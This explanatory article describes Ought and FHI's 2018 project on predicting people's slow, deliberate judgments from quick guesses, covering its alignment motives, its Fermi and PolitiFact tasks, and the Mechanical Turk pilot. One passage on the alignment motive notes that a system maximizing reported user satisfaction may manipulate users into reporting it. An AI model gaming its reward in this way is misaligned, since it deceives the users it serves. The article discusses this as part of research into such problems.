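# Ought's experiments on predicting slow human judgments from fast ones

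## What the project asked and why

Predicting Slow Judgments was a research project that asked whether a machine-learning program could predict what a person will conclude after careful thought, if most of its training examples record only people's quick guesses. Ought, a San Francisco non-profit that studies how machine learning can support human reasoning, ran the project with the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford. They published their results in July 2018.

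Their standard example was a claim Mitt Romney made in a television interview in May 2012, while running for US president. He said that as governor of Massachusetts he had not just slowed the growth of the state's government but had cut it. Someone who doesn't know the state's budget figures and has only twenty seconds to judge the claim can do little better than guess 50%. In his slides *Predicting Slow Judgment*, Owain Evans of FHI described an imaginary judge, Alice, who gives the claim a 50% chance of being true after 20 seconds, 40% after 60, 20% after 320, and 25% after 540. After long research, she gives it 0%. Evans made up these numbers as an illustration.

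Jacobson (2012) did this research for the fact-checking site PolitiFact in *Mitt Romney said he "actually cut" spending as Massachusetts governor*, using the state's spending totals. Spending rose from $22.47 billion in fiscal year 2002 to $27.92 billion in 2007, a little under 5% a year. Adjusted for inflation, it fell by about 0.3% over the whole period. Jacobson decided that unadjusted dollars were the fair measure because Romney hadn't qualified his claim, and rated it False. Someone who had found only the inflation-adjusted figures might have leaned toward believing the claim, so it is not odd that Alice's estimate moves back up at one point, even though more time helps on the whole.

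Suppose Alice gives her twenty-second guess on thousands of political statements but fully researches only a few dozen. The project asked whether a model could learn from these judgments to predict what she would think of the other statements after researching them. The *Predicting Slow Judgments* code repository gives two conditions for this kind of problem. Reaching a confident answer takes a long or expensive process, but a quick guess is possible and contains useful information. Many practical problems seem to meet these conditions. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller et al., 2018), the project's technical report, lists a juror's verdict, a doctor's advice after a thorough examination, and a researcher's opinion of a paper after reading it closely.

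### What a slow label costs, and what a cheap one leaves out

A model of this type learns from labels, which are the answers it should reproduce. Evans and colleagues imagine a video lecture whose errors a person would find only after five hours of fact-checking. At five hours of skilled work per label, a million labels would take about 2,500 people working full time for a year. About four people could give a million thirty-second reactions in the same time. Sites such as YouTube and Reddit get quick reactions without paying for them, because their users click, share and vote anyway.

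Quick guesses can stand in for some of the missing labels because human thinking often works like an anytime algorithm, a procedure that can stop at any moment and still return an answer of the right form. The longer it runs, the better the answer tends to be. But the technical report acknowledges that a person halfway through a long calculation may have no idea of the result, and an early guess is then worth very little. The hope was that a model could learn to tell when quick guesses are informative. When a question is very easy or hopelessly hard for someone, their quick guess and considered view will nearly coincide, so the guess can almost replace the slower judgment. A fixed budget might therefore go further on a mixture of quick and slow judgments than on slow ones alone.

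The lecture example also shows why training on fast judgments alone isn't enough. A recommender system that learns from clicks and "likes" learns mostly from snap reactions. Those are good enough to reject a lecture that is inaudible or off-topic, since hurried and careful viewers agree about such lectures. But they disagree about a lecture that looks useful but is full of mistakes. The system would follow the hurried viewers and recommend that lecture even to a student writing a thesis, who wants the careful viewers' recommendation.

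Evans argued that training on easily collected signals may at first do well by the standard of slow judgments, but that the signals and the judgments will ultimately diverge. Among ordinary lectures, appeal and quality go together to some extent, but a system that searches for the most appealing lectures will sooner or later find some that are appealing without being good. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a worse outcome, in which a system that maximizes the satisfaction users report may end up manipulating them into reporting it. The paper treats this as a case of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

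The technical report accepts that video sites are meant to entertain and that snap reactions predict entertainment well enough. But it notes that people also use these sites to learn or to make business decisions, and would then prefer videos they would rate highly on reflection. That seems right, though it limits the claim to some uses of a recommender.

The divergence was a reason for the project, but the experiments didn't test it. Evans kept the tasks to classification, where a model only predicts an answer and takes no action, because this was more tractable. No system in the experiments optimized an easily collected signal, such as clicks, to the point where it stopped being a useful guide. Evans's longer-term goal was for training on slow judgments to compete with training on these signals: a similar speed in use, a data set of similar size, and a training time that isn't twenty times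 as long. Otherwise developers would have a strong practical reason to keep using clicks.

### The alignment motive

AI alignment is the problem of keeping AI systems in line with what people want, including systems more capable than their overseers. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom Evans and colleagues thank for conversations about the project, described one approach in *Approval directed agents*, an essay on Arbital. In the essay, an agent named Arthur has an overseer named Hugh. Before each action, Arthur estimates how Hugh would rate each available option if he considered it at length, then takes the option with the highest expected rating. In one version, Arthur estimates what Hugh would answer if he had a few hours to decide.

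Hugh does not actually spend those hours. The arrangement is attractive because he can hypothetically think deeply about billions of small decisions while doing something else. But it depends on Arthur's predictions of judgments that nobody has made. If Arthur has learned only Hugh's first reactions, he has the same problem as the lecture recommender. Data on considered approval is also scarce. Christiano remarks that there is far more evidence about what causes what than about what a user approves of. Christiano chose hours rather than years because very long reflection might change Hugh's priorities in ways no one foresaw, while a few hours at a desk stay close to ordinary life.

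Evans and colleagues connect their work to a related idea, an AI that decides at each step as a human would. They think this is promising only if the AI imitates deliberate judgments rather than hasty ones. They suggest that a system making thousands of human-like slow judgments per second could exceed human abilities, and that people could still follow what it was doing.

Arthur will often be wrong about Hugh, so its stated probabilities should match actual frequencies, a property called calibration. As Ought put it on ThinkAgain, its website for volunteers, things that a calibrated person calls "90% likely" happen roughly 90% of the time. The project's tasks were plausibly AI-complete, meaning that their general form would require human-level general intelligence, so nobody expected high accuracy on every prediction. Ought wanted a model that makes confident predictions where it has found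 a pattern and reports its uncertainty elsewhere. *Predicting Slow Judgments*, Ought's project page, explains that in a situation unlike any in its training, such a model could request guidance from a human or fall back on an action known to be safe.

Christiano's essay gives an example in which even a small doubt matters. Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, Arthur drives, because driving is most likely to be best. If Hugh instead penalizes a collapse heavily, as Christiano recommends, Arthur's choice depends on that 1%, and a model that rounded it down to zero would choose badly.

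Ought also had a use for such predictions in iterated amplification, a training scheme also called iterated distillation and amplification. Amplification means producing better judgments by giving a person more time or helpers. Distillation means training a fast model to predict those judgments. In the version of Christiano and colleagues, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, several copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The model then trains on the combined result, becomes a slightly better helper, and the cycle repeats. At first the model answers at random and is no help, so the amplified system is in effect just the person. The first round of distillation therefore means predicting what an unaided human concludes after thinking a question through, which is the task Ought and FHI had chosen. Real human data mattered here because Christiano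 and colleagues had used artificial puzzles in their experiments and replaced the person with a hand-coded algorithm.

The two motives are separable. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, a later look back at Christiano's work, treats approval-directed agents and the amplification scheme as two foundations of his programme. Someone who doubts amplification can still want predictions of considered approval. The idea of approval-directed agents was also used later in *MONA*, a training method that draws explicitly on Christiano's proposals and in which an agent gets its foresight only from an overseer's forward-looking approval.

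### Judgments, truth and two kinds of error

A judge (called a "user" in the technical report) is a person who answers the questions. Each question is a statement that is either true or false, and the judge gives a probability that it is true. In the main experiment, the judge did this at the end of each of three back-to-back time periods. These probabilities are the fast, medium and slow judgments, in that order. The three periods together lasted at most eight minutes, compared with the five hours in the lecture example or the five days of thought that Evans mentions in his slides.

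Ground truth is the answer treated as correct. For the questions about quantities, which judges had to estimate without looking anything up, it is a computed value. For the political statements, it is the verdict of PolitiFact's fact-checkers, which is also a human judgment, though a slower and more expert one. Evans acknowledged that some of these verdicts are wrong.

Two errors are easy to confuse. Judge error is the mean squared difference between the judges' probabilities and the ground truth, with true counted as 1 and false as 0. Prediction error is the mean squared difference between a model's prediction and the judge's actual slow judgment; the ground truth does not enter into it. Take Alice again, with two statements and two invented models:

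| | Statement 1 | Statement 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 0 (false) | 1 (true) |
| Alice's slow judgment | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Model A's prediction | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Model B's prediction | 0 | 1 |

Alice's judge error is (0.3² + 0.4²) / 2 = 0.125. Model A misses her first answer by 0.1 and matches her second, for a prediction error of 0.005. Model B predicts the correct answer to both statements with full confidence, but its prediction error is 0.125, twenty-five times as large, because Alice was not certain about either statement. The two kinds of error also have different baselines. A judge who always answers 50% has a judge error of exactly 0.25 on any set of questions, while a model that always predicts 50% for Alice has a prediction error of only 0.025, because both her answers were close to 50%.

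Evans wanted to reward a model for reproducing Alice's doubts because the judgments he ultimately cared about depend on preferences. How useful a lecture is to a particular student, for example, has no true answer apart from what the student would conclude. Factual questions were convenient for practice because researchers could also check whether extra time made the judges more accurate.

### People and dates

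Evans wrote the technical report with Chris Cundy, Zachary Kenton and Thomas McGrath, all at Oxford, and with Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ryan Carey and Andrew Schreiber of Ought. Neal Jean and Girish Sastry did important early work. A grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds AI safety research, supported Evans and Stuhlmüller.

Evans presented pilot results in December 2017 at a workshop of NIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in a talk listed as *Machine Learning for Human Deliberative Judgment*. Models in the pilot had to predict the ground truth, which stood in for a person's answer after long deliberation, while the main experiment had them predict the individual's own slow judgment. The technical report is dated 13 July 2018. In its progress update of 16 July, Ought announced that it would hold off on further prediction work.

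The prediction experiments came before Ought's experiments of late 2018 and 2019, which also used human participants but studied factored cognition, in which a hard question is split into small pieces, each handled by someone who does not see the whole. By its update of 31 December 2018, Ought had spent about 100 participant-hours on factored cognition experiments in half a year and was not actively working on any machine-learning projects. The 2019 experiments moved from breaking down tasks to breaking down the evaluation of experts' work. They ended at the close of that year, according to Ought's *Automating reasoning about the future at Ought*.

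## Choosing questions that reward deliberation

Plenty of existing data recorded what people had concluded after careful thought. Evans and colleagues considered film reviews, reviewers' scores for academic papers, court verdicts and the rulings of political fact-checkers. None of these includes the same person's first impression of the same film, paper or defendant, so a model couldn't learn from them how well a first impression predicts the final view. They also don't record how long each judgment took.

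Peer reviews came fairly close to what the project needed. *A Dataset of Peer Reviews (PeerRead)* (Kang, Ammar et al., 2018) describes a collection of 10,770 expert reviews of about 3,000 papers. Reviewers for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, gave each paper a recommendation from 1 to 10 and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Confidence is a poor measure of effort, since a specialist may be sure after ten minutes and a newcomer still unsure after a day. The reviews are also anonymous, which makes it hard to learn an individual reviewer's preferences across papers.

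Evans and colleagues mention one exception. Gamaleldin Elsayed and others recorded judgments under different time limits in their work on images that fool human viewers. But that task was not AI-complete, and even the slower judgments were quick, so Evans's team had to write its own questions and collect the answers itself.

They wanted tasks with four properties:

- The general form of the task is AI-complete, as the medical and legal judgments that motivated the project plausibly are.
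- Fast judgments are informative about slow ones.
- People can make progress by thinking or by gathering evidence.
- A ground truth is available.

This list contains some tension, because quick guesses have to be good enough to be worth collecting, but not so good that extra minutes add nothing and the slow judgment is the same as the quick one. The ground truth was only a convenience, since the prediction problem doesn't require questions to have correct answers.

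### Fermi comparisons

In a Fermi comparison, the judge has to estimate whether a quantity is smaller than a given number, without looking anything up and in about four minutes at most. Evans and his collaborators used a Python script to generate the questions and compute the answers. Some questions involve a single quantity, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. Others combine unrelated quantities.

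One example in the technical report asks whether the population of Moscow, multiplied by the smaller angle in degrees between the hands of a clock at 1:45, is less than 15,000,000. A judge with fifteen seconds might remember that Moscow has more than ten million people, notice that this is not far from 15,000,000, and run out of time before thinking about the clock. That judge would probably enter something near 50%. With a few minutes, the judge can work through the pieces:

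1. The hour hand moves half a degree per minute. At 1:45 it is 105 minutes past twelve, so it stands at 52.5°.
2. The minute hand moves six degrees per minute, so it stands at 270°.
3. The hands are 217.5° apart in one direction and 142.5° in the other. The smaller angle is 142.5°.
4. Moscow had about 12.5 million people at the time, and 12.5 million × 142.5 is about 1.78 billion.

The product is more than a hundred times the limit, so the statement is false. Even a rough calculation gives the right answer. Someone who forgets that the hour hand has moved past the 1 gets an angle of 120° and still concludes that the statement is false. For a city of ten million, any angle above 1.5° puts the product over the limit, so a judge who noticed this could have answered 0% within the first fifteen seconds.

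Extra time helps more on other questions. One is whether the weight in pounds of $600 worth of quarters, multiplied by the area of Canada in square miles, is less than 328,000,000. The 2,400 quarters weigh 5.67 grams each, or about 30 pounds in total, and Canada covers about 3.9 million square miles. The product is roughly 116 million, so the answer is yes. A judge who knew Canada's area but guessed 100 pounds for the coins would get about 390 million and answer no.

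At the other extreme, Evans's slides include a question that starts with the production budget of the film *The Force Awakens* in millions, subtracts the value of three dimes and two pennies in cents, subtracts the maximum speed of a horsefly, and asks whether the result is below 1343. The film cost a few hundred million dollars and everything else makes the number smaller, so the answer is yes and thinking about horseflies is a waste of time. (The question doesn't give a unit for the speed, though here it makes no difference.)

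These examples fit the requirement that quick guesses be informative on some questions and inadequate on others. They also show how a person can make progress by splitting a quantity into parts and estimating each one. The blue whale question is harder to split this way, so a judge who has no idea what a whale weighs may have little more basis for an estimate after four minutes than after fifteen seconds.

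AI-completeness is more doubtful. Evans and colleagues claim it only for a generalized version of the task, in which the questions are new and draw on any part of a person's knowledge of the world, as in a demanding job interview. Their example is estimating the mass of the atmosphere. The script's questions were much narrower. The script needed the underlying quantities to compute the answers, so a program with the same figures could have calculated every answer without general intelligence. But the project was trying to predict judges, and such a program could not have predicted which of them would forget about the clock.

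The script's one clear advantage was that it could generate questions with almost no effort. Ought included the script in the public code repository and suggested that more questions, even without human answers, might help a model learn to process the wording.

### Political statements

In the Politifact task, a judge decides whether a statement by a US politician or journalist is true. The judge sees some background information, can search the web, and has up to eight minutes in total. Evans and colleagues downloaded the statements and verdicts through politifact.com's API, an interface that lets programs request data. They followed Wang (2017), whose *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* used 12,836 statements from the same site to train programs to detect fake news. Wang's collection included the fact-checkers' written reasons but no quick judgments.

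One of the technical report's examples is a claim by Rob Portman that Ohio had lost over 100,000 more jobs since the stimulus package passed. The claim comes from a television advertisement in Portman's Senate campaign (Koff, 2010, *Portman uses new and improved job-loss number to criticize stimulus*). To check it, a judge has to find employment figures for Ohio and decide which months to compare. Another example is Mark Zaccaria's claim that James Langevin "voted to spend $3 billion for a jet engine no one wants." A judge can look up the vote, but has to decide what "no one wants" means and what evidence would count against it. Evans compared this mix of research and interpretation to law and academic work, and the Fermi task to mathematics, science and games.

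The Politifact task is more plausibly AI-complete, since statements can concern anything from economics to global warming and checking them takes both careful reading and research. Wang's results suggest that the language models of 2017 could infer little about a statement's rating from wording and background facts alone. His best model used each statement's text and details such as the speaker's party, job and past ratings. It picked the right one of PolitiFact's six ratings 27.4% of the time, compared with 20.8% for always picking the most common rating. The fine scale was part of the difficulty, since even a careful reader might struggle to tell "half true" from "mostly true."

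Evans's slides illustrate how quick guesses might relate to slow ones in this task, using more invented judgments by Alice, his imaginary judge:

| Statement | 20 seconds | 320 seconds | 540 seconds | After long research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obama will enforce Sharia law | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Rubio skipped 18 defense votes | 50% | 55% | 90% | 100% |
| The Keynesian response is right | 50% | 50% | 50% | 20% |

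For the Sharia claim, a model can predict her slow judgment from her first guess alone. For the Rubio claim, she seems to find the decisive evidence between the fifth and ninth minutes, and she would have missed it with a shorter time limit. Her judgment of the Keynesian economics claim doesn't change at all in nine minutes. Even when progress on a question is possible in principle, a volunteer may not make much in the time they are willing to give it.

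The ground truth is less solid here than in the Fermi task. According to PolitiFact, a writer researches the claim and recommends a ruling, and a panel of at least three editors decides. The editors ask whether the statement is literally true and whether there is another way to read it, according to a description published by WRAL, a North Carolina broadcaster. Two of three votes settle the rating. The choice of reading mattered for Romney's claim about cutting government, because Jacobson had to choose between raw and inflation-adjusted dollars. PolitiFact's scale also includes "half true," so a task that treats every statement as either true or false is cruder than the fact-checkers' verdicts.

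Wang checked a random sample of the fact-checkers' reports and mostly agreed with them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). That is reassuring, but Wang was reading the fact-checkers' own arguments, so the result doesn't show how often a second team starting from scratch would reach the same rating.

### Machine-learning papers

The third task asked machine-learning researchers to rate papers in their field. FHI's call for volunteers described it as "Deciding how much you like a Machine Learning paper." Evans and colleagues report the question as "How useful is this paper for your research?" They preferred this to asking whether a conference should accept the paper because they wanted a subjective judgment.

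Of the three tasks, judging research papers best matched the project's aim. It resembles the example of a student who wants to know which lectures will help with a thesis. Ought argued that predicting someone's opinion of a new paper requires understanding both its technical details and the reader's preferences, such as whether they like detailed proofs or explanations in words. That makes the task plausibly AI-complete. It also seems likely that a researcher's impression after a minute with the abstract would help predict their considered view, and that their judgment would improve with further reading.

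Rating papers has no ground truth, which may have made the task less attractive to volunteers. On the ThinkAgain website, Ought offered people who played the other two games feedback on their accuracy and calibration, but promised people who rated papers only recommendations for other papers they might like. There were also fewer possible volunteers, because anyone could attempt the arithmetic or politics questions but only researchers could rate how useful a paper was for their research.

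The paper-evaluation task failed because volunteers provided too little data, as Evans and colleagues say in a footnote. The technical report doesn't discuss the task anywhere else or give model results for it. The code repository lists human answers for the Fermi and Politifact tasks only. The project's published findings all come from Fermi comparisons and political statements, and FHI's summary of the finished work names only those two. Ought's project page can give a different impression, because it discusses all three tasks under "the tasks we have chosen" and describes ThinkAgain as including a game about evaluating papers. Despite the failure, Evans and colleagues thought that some variant of the paper task would be worth doing.

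### Predicting the truth or predicting the person

With only factual questions left, the models could predict whether each statement is true instead of predicting people's judgments. A program that could do this would be useful. PolitiFact had already produced thousands of verdicts to train it on, and the training wouldn't require repeated answers from the same people.

Evans raised this objection in his slides. He was interested in judgments that depend on preferences, but he also pointed out that PolitiFact's verdicts are fallible expert judgments, so a model that predicts them is still predicting human judgment.

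The interest in preferences is the stronger reason. If some verdicts are wrong, that is a reason to look for better ones, but it doesn't explain why anyone would want Alice's opinion instead. Even questions that seem more objective than personal taste can get different answers from different people. Kang and colleagues describe an experiment at the 2014 NIPS conference, where the organizers sent a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees of reviewers. The committees made different acceptance decisions on more than a quarter of those papers.

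Evans's slides add a second imaginary judge, Bob, who also considers Romney's claim. Bob gives it 55% after 20 seconds, then 70% after 60, and stays at 70% through the ninth minute, by which time Alice is down to 25%. A model meant to predict Bob's slow judgment should answer 70%, even though Bob is wrong about the claim.

But this example also shows a drawback of testing the idea on factual questions, where more deliberation tends to bring people's answers closer together. The longer the judges think, the less there is to learn about them as individuals. Alice and Bob disagree after nine minutes because they have found different evidence or read it differently. If Bob kept going, he would probably find the state's spending totals and lower his estimate to near Alice's 0%. By contrast, two researchers who rate the same paper for usefulness may grow further apart as they read, because one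 needs the method and the other doesn't.

Judges could still differ in what they knew. Evans and colleagues expected some to be better at questions about science and others at questions about sport. A model could learn these differences in skill without learning anything about what a person values. A low prediction error on these tasks would also be hard to interpret. If most judges move toward the correct answer given time, a model can predict them fairly well by working out what is true, but that method would not help it predict which paper Alice would find useful.

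## The 2017 pilot with paid participants

For the pilot, Evans and his collaborators hired judges on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments. The slides for his NIPS talk reproduce pages from a draft paper that describes the design.

The pilot had 500 questions for each task, half true and half false. The team recruited 250 workers per task and screened out anyone who failed a standard reasoning test. Workers saw the question, a form for entering a probability and a bar that counted down the time. They also had a scratchpad for Fermi comparisons and a restricted version of Google search for political statements.

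Each worker gave four probabilities for every question, one at the end of each of four back-to-back periods. The time limits, counted from the start of the question, were:

| Task | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi | 5 seconds | 20 seconds | 80 seconds | 320 seconds |
| Politifact | 20 seconds | 60 seconds | 180 seconds | 540 seconds |

The Politifact limits triple at each step if counted from the start of the question, and the Fermi limits quadruple, though the team described each period as three times as long as the one before. Political statements got more time because workers might want to search the web. The same person answered under all four limits, so differences between groups of people can't explain any improvement with time.

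Workers received base pay regardless of their answers, plus a bonus based on their mean squared error. They started with ten questions and could choose to continue in batches of ten as long as at least 70% of their answers so far were correct. On average, workers answered 24 questions in the Fermi task and 14 in the Politifact task. They were between 19 and 73 years old, with a mean age of 35, and about half had at least a bachelor's degree.

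The team collected 37,562 responses, counting each of the four probabilities separately. This total fits the averages in the draft, which imply about 24,000 responses for Fermi and 14,000 for Politifact. But another of Evans's slides lists about 20,000 Politifact judgments from about 150 judges, or about 11 per question, while the draft lists 250 workers and an average of 7 per question. The draft's average for Fermi is 11, so the two tasks may be mixed up on the slide, though 150 judges matches neither task. The slide may also describe a different version of the data. Ought's code repository describes no separate pilot data that would resolve the discrepancy, so the sample sizes are best treated as approximate.

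### Accuracy, confidence and squared error

More time made the workers more accurate on both tasks. In the percentages below, an answer is correct if it falls on the right side of 50%. The base rate is roughly what someone would score by giving the same answer to every question.

| Task | Base rate | Quickest judgment | Slowest judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi | 51% | 59% | 79% |
| Politifact | 52% | 56% | 65% |

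Evans concluded that even the quickest judgments were informative. For political statements, they beat the base rate by only four percentage points. But average accuracy may understate how useful some quick answers are. After five seconds, workers on the Fermi task entered 50% most of the time, indicating that they didn't know yet. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of the answers were exactly 50% and each counted as half right. The remaining answers would have to be right about 73% of the time to bring the average to 59%. A model could then rely on quick answers that favored one side and use other information when the answer was 50%.

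By the last period, most answers to Fermi questions were 0% or 100%. Political judgments also became more confident with time. This is a good thing if the confidence is justified, but squared error penalizes a confident mistake heavily, so a person can become more accurate and still get a worse score. Here is an invented worker, Carol, who answers three questions:

| Correct answer | Quick judgment | Squared error | Slow judgment | Squared error |
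|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 60% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.01 |
| False | 60% | 0.36 | 10% | 0.01 |
| True | 40% | 0.36 | 0% | 1.00 |
| **Mean** | | **0.29** | | **0.34** |

With more time, Carol goes from one correct answer to two, but her judge error rises from 0.29 to 0.34 because she is now certain about the question she gets wrong.

Squared error tended to rise with time in the Politifact task and fall in the Fermi task. Workers differed a lot, so the team divided them into five equal groups by accuracy. On the Fermi task, squared error fell only for the more accurate workers. On political statements, according to Evans, even the most accurate fifth stopped improving after about 200 seconds. If the team sorted the workers by the same answers that it then plotted, some of the difference between groups is due to luck, since a worker who happened to get easy questions would land in a high-accuracy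 group.

A short calculation suggests why the two tasks came apart. Suppose a judge picks the correct side of 50% a fraction *a* of the time and always states the same confidence *c* in the side they pick. Their expected squared error is

*a*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *a*)*c*²

This error is lowest when *c* equals *a*, meaning the judge is calibrated. It rises back to 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, when *c* reaches 2*a* − 0.5. For a judge who is right 65% of the time, the average for the slowest political judgments, this happens at 80% confidence. A judge with this accuracy who routinely claims to be 90% sure would do better to answer 50% every time, and one who always claims certainty has an error of 0.35. A judge who is right 79% of the time and always claims certainty has an error of 0.21, which is still better than 0.25. So workers on the Fermi task could be quite overconfident and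 still improve their scores, while workers on the Politifact task had much less room for overconfidence. Real workers were surer of some answers than others, so this is only a rough guide to what happened.

Salikutluk and Jäkel (2025) found the same combination of better answers and too much confidence outside Mechanical Turk. In *Deliberation in Guesstimation*, they asked ten German university students for numerical estimates, such as the number of smartphone users in Dhaka. The students had 30 seconds for a gut answer and then eight minutes to improve it with a web search and a calculator. Deliberation improved the answers significantly. In a second experiment, participants gave a distribution of possible values after deliberating, and they were generally overconfident.

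### How much thinking the extra time bought

Workers in the pilot spent more time when they were allowed more, but mostly stopped well before the limit. In the Politifact task, few used all of the longer periods. The 65% accuracy is therefore for paid workers who were allowed nine minutes, and it is weak evidence of how accurate a person would be after nine minutes of actual research. A "slow" judgment may have taken hardly longer than a quick one.

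The team also counted how often workers changed their minds, meaning that a worker's probability went from below 50% at the end of one period to above 50% at the end of the next, or the reverse.

| Task | Second period | Third period | Fourth period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi | 13% | 13% | 6% |
| Politifact | 12% | 11% | 5% |

The fourth period was the longest, taking up four of the five minutes and twenty seconds for a Fermi question and six of the nine minutes for a political statement. Yet workers changed their minds about half as often as in the third period. Perhaps most of them had already found the answer they were going to find. They may also have given up or got bored, and it isn't possible to tell from the rates alone.

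This definition doesn't count a worker who goes from exactly 50% to 95% as having changed their mind, even though they have learned something. Since so many Fermi answers started at 50%, the low rates don't mean that deliberation rarely mattered. They do suggest that workers who had picked a side usually stayed on it, which makes an early committed answer a good guide to the final one.

People given time to work out an answer may still guess, even under close supervision. Salikutluk and Jäkel had their students think aloud and reminded them to keep talking whenever they fell silent for about 20 seconds. Of the 55 answers the students gave after deliberating, 17 were pure guesses. In another six, they researched one part of the question and guessed the rest, for example by looking up Dhaka's population and assuming that 80% of the people there had a smartphone.

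### The 70% rule and the people who remained

Workers needed 70% accuracy to continue past ten answers, so that the team wouldn't pay for dozens more from people who were careless or bad at the task. The rule also reduced those people's share of the judgments in the data.

The 250 workers on the Fermi task answered an average of 24 questions each, but half of them answered 11 or fewer, so that half supplied at most 23% of the data. The busiest worker answered 77. On political statements, half of the workers answered 10 or fewer and the busiest answered 86. The remaining answers came from people who had passed the accuracy requirement and wanted to continue.

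If the team averaged over answers, these people had more weight in the averages, so 79% and 65% probably overstate what a typical worker would achieve. The rule would matter most on political statements, where the average slow judgment was below the 70% threshold. A study of ordinary people's ability to check political claims would need to correct for this. It is less of a problem for training a model, since developers would want considered judgments from capable judges.

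Ten questions are also a noisy test. Someone who guesses at random has about a 17% chance of getting at least seven right, and someone who is usually right 80% of the time has about a 12% chance of falling short and losing the option to continue. The team applied the rule again after every batch, to all the answers so far, so lucky guessers would tend to drop out later, but good judges who fell short by bad luck could not continue.

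The rule also made the data less useful for modelling individuals. A model needs many answers from one person to learn how that person differs from everyone else, but the rule produced long records mainly for accurate workers and only short ones for those who often made mistakes. The workers with long records were probably more alike than the full group of 250. This had little effect on the pilot's own models, which only had to find the correct answer.

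### Spending the same human time in different ways

When the pilot's models predicted the ground truth for a new question, they also had human guesses about that question, so their task was largely to combine several people's opinions into a better one. Evans listed prediction without such guesses as future work. A model that combines opinions well may not be good at predicting one person's slow judgment, which the later models had to do.

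Because guesses take human time, the team asked how best to divide a fixed amount of it between quick and slower judgments. One option was to collect 9.8 of the quickest judgments for every slower one. The other lowered that ratio to 2.3, with fewer quick guesses and more judgments from people who had had time to calculate or do research.

Suppose a quick judgment takes twenty seconds and a slower one three minutes. At the first ratio, an hour of human time is enough for about 94 quick judgments and 10 slower ones. At the second, it is enough for about 37 and 16. The team also counted seven minutes of human time for every ground-truth answer that a model trained on, as if a person had worked it out. The team already had these answers, but counting the time made the exercise more like a case where someone has to pay for every slow label.

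On both tasks, the budget with more of the slower judgments gave better predictions, and Evans concluded that time for research and calculation helps the models. The result could have gone the other way, because a full 320-second judgment on a Fermi question takes as long as 64 five-second guesses, and the average of 64 guesses can be much better than any one of them.

Averaging works when people make different mistakes, because the mistakes partly cancel out. It can't make up for a calculation that nobody has had time to do. If nearly all of the 64 people enter 50% on the Moscow question, the average will also be close to 50%, and one person with a few minutes to work on the question will add more information than the average does.

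Quick opinions can still be useful on other material. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) asked 1,128 Americans on Mechanical Turk to rate the accuracy of 207 news articles after reading only the headline and opening lines. The average rating from a small, politically balanced group agreed well with the ratings of three professional fact-checkers who had researched the articles. Facebook's algorithms had flagged these articles for checking, and signs of a dubious story may be easier to spot quickly than a wrong figure in a politician's claim. The 65% accuracy of individual workers in the pilot therefore doesn't show how accurate a group of them could be, and the value of slower judgments probably depends a good deal on the questions.

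The pilot also couldn't test the project's hope that a mixture of quick and slow judgments would beat slow judgments alone, because both budgets paid for a mixture. If anything, the result favours shifting money from quick judgments to slower ones, at least when there are nearly ten quick judgments for every slower one. The pilot had only 500 questions per task and used a few simple algorithms, which was a reason to collect more data. Evans put that first on his list of next steps.

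### Why the team stopped paying for answers

Evans and colleagues used Mechanical Turk only for the pilot. They found it hard to design a payment scheme that would lead workers to make a good-faith effort and not cheat. They mention that a worker could answer 50% to every question or look up the answers to Fermi questions.

A bonus based on squared error encourages workers to report what they believe. A worker who believes a statement is 70% likely to be true gets the best expected score by entering 70%, so there is no reason to exaggerate or play safe. But such a bonus doesn't ensure that finding out more is worth the worker's time.

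A worker who answers 50% for every statement gets a squared error of 0.25 without any thought. A perfectly calibrated worker who judges 65% of political statements correctly, and always gives 65% confidence, gets about 0.23. That is a small gain for what may be several minutes of research per statement. Squared error on political statements tended to rise as workers spent more time, so many might have earned a larger bonus by keeping their first answer.

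A larger bonus for accuracy would give workers more reason to make an effort, but also more reason to cheat on the Fermi task. Someone who looks up the area of Canada and the weight of a quarter can answer the question about them with an error close to zero. The 70% rule also encouraged cheating, because accurate workers could go on to more paid questions. Experimenters can't easily tell whether a worker at home has opened a second browser window.

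Cheating would also distort the pilot's main result. Workers had time to look up answers in 320 seconds but not in five. If some did, part of the rise from 59% to 79% came from searching rather than thinking, and the Fermi task rewards deliberation less than it appears to. This is less of a concern for the Politifact figures, because searching was part of that task.

Other researchers have continued to pay Mechanical Turk workers to judge PolitiFact statements, with different safeguards. In *The COVID-19 Infodemic* (2020), workers had to link to their source and write at least 15 words of explanation. The researchers built their own search engine, which removed PolitiFact from the results so that workers couldn't copy its verdict. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) describes a study that included one obviously true and one obviously false statement in each set of eleven to catch inattentive workers,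 and required workers to spend at least two seconds on each statement.

These safeguards suit fact-checking better than Fermi estimation. A link and an explanation show that a fact-checker found some evidence, but a worker making a Fermi estimate can secretly look up Canada's area and then write down a plausible guess. The studies also asked for less time. *In Crowd Veritas* reports a payment of $1.50 for the whole set, which the researchers chose so that workers would earn at least the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. At that wage, $1.50 pays for about twelve minutes, or little more than a minute per statement, compared with the nine minutes the pilot allowed. Check questions can show that someone read a statement, but not that they kept researching it until further work stopped being useful.

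Salikutluk and Jäkel let participants search the web, but chose questions whose answers were behind paywalls or in unpublished data to avoid the problem of participants looking them up. The participants were students who worked in a laboratory for course credit, and the researchers recorded their screens and search terms. Supervising the hundreds of people in the pilot this way would have been expensive.

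For the main experiment, Evans and colleagues turned to volunteers who wanted to get better at judging probabilities. Ought offered them feedback instead of a bonus, and this feedback would have been useless to anyone who looked up the answers or entered 50% every time.

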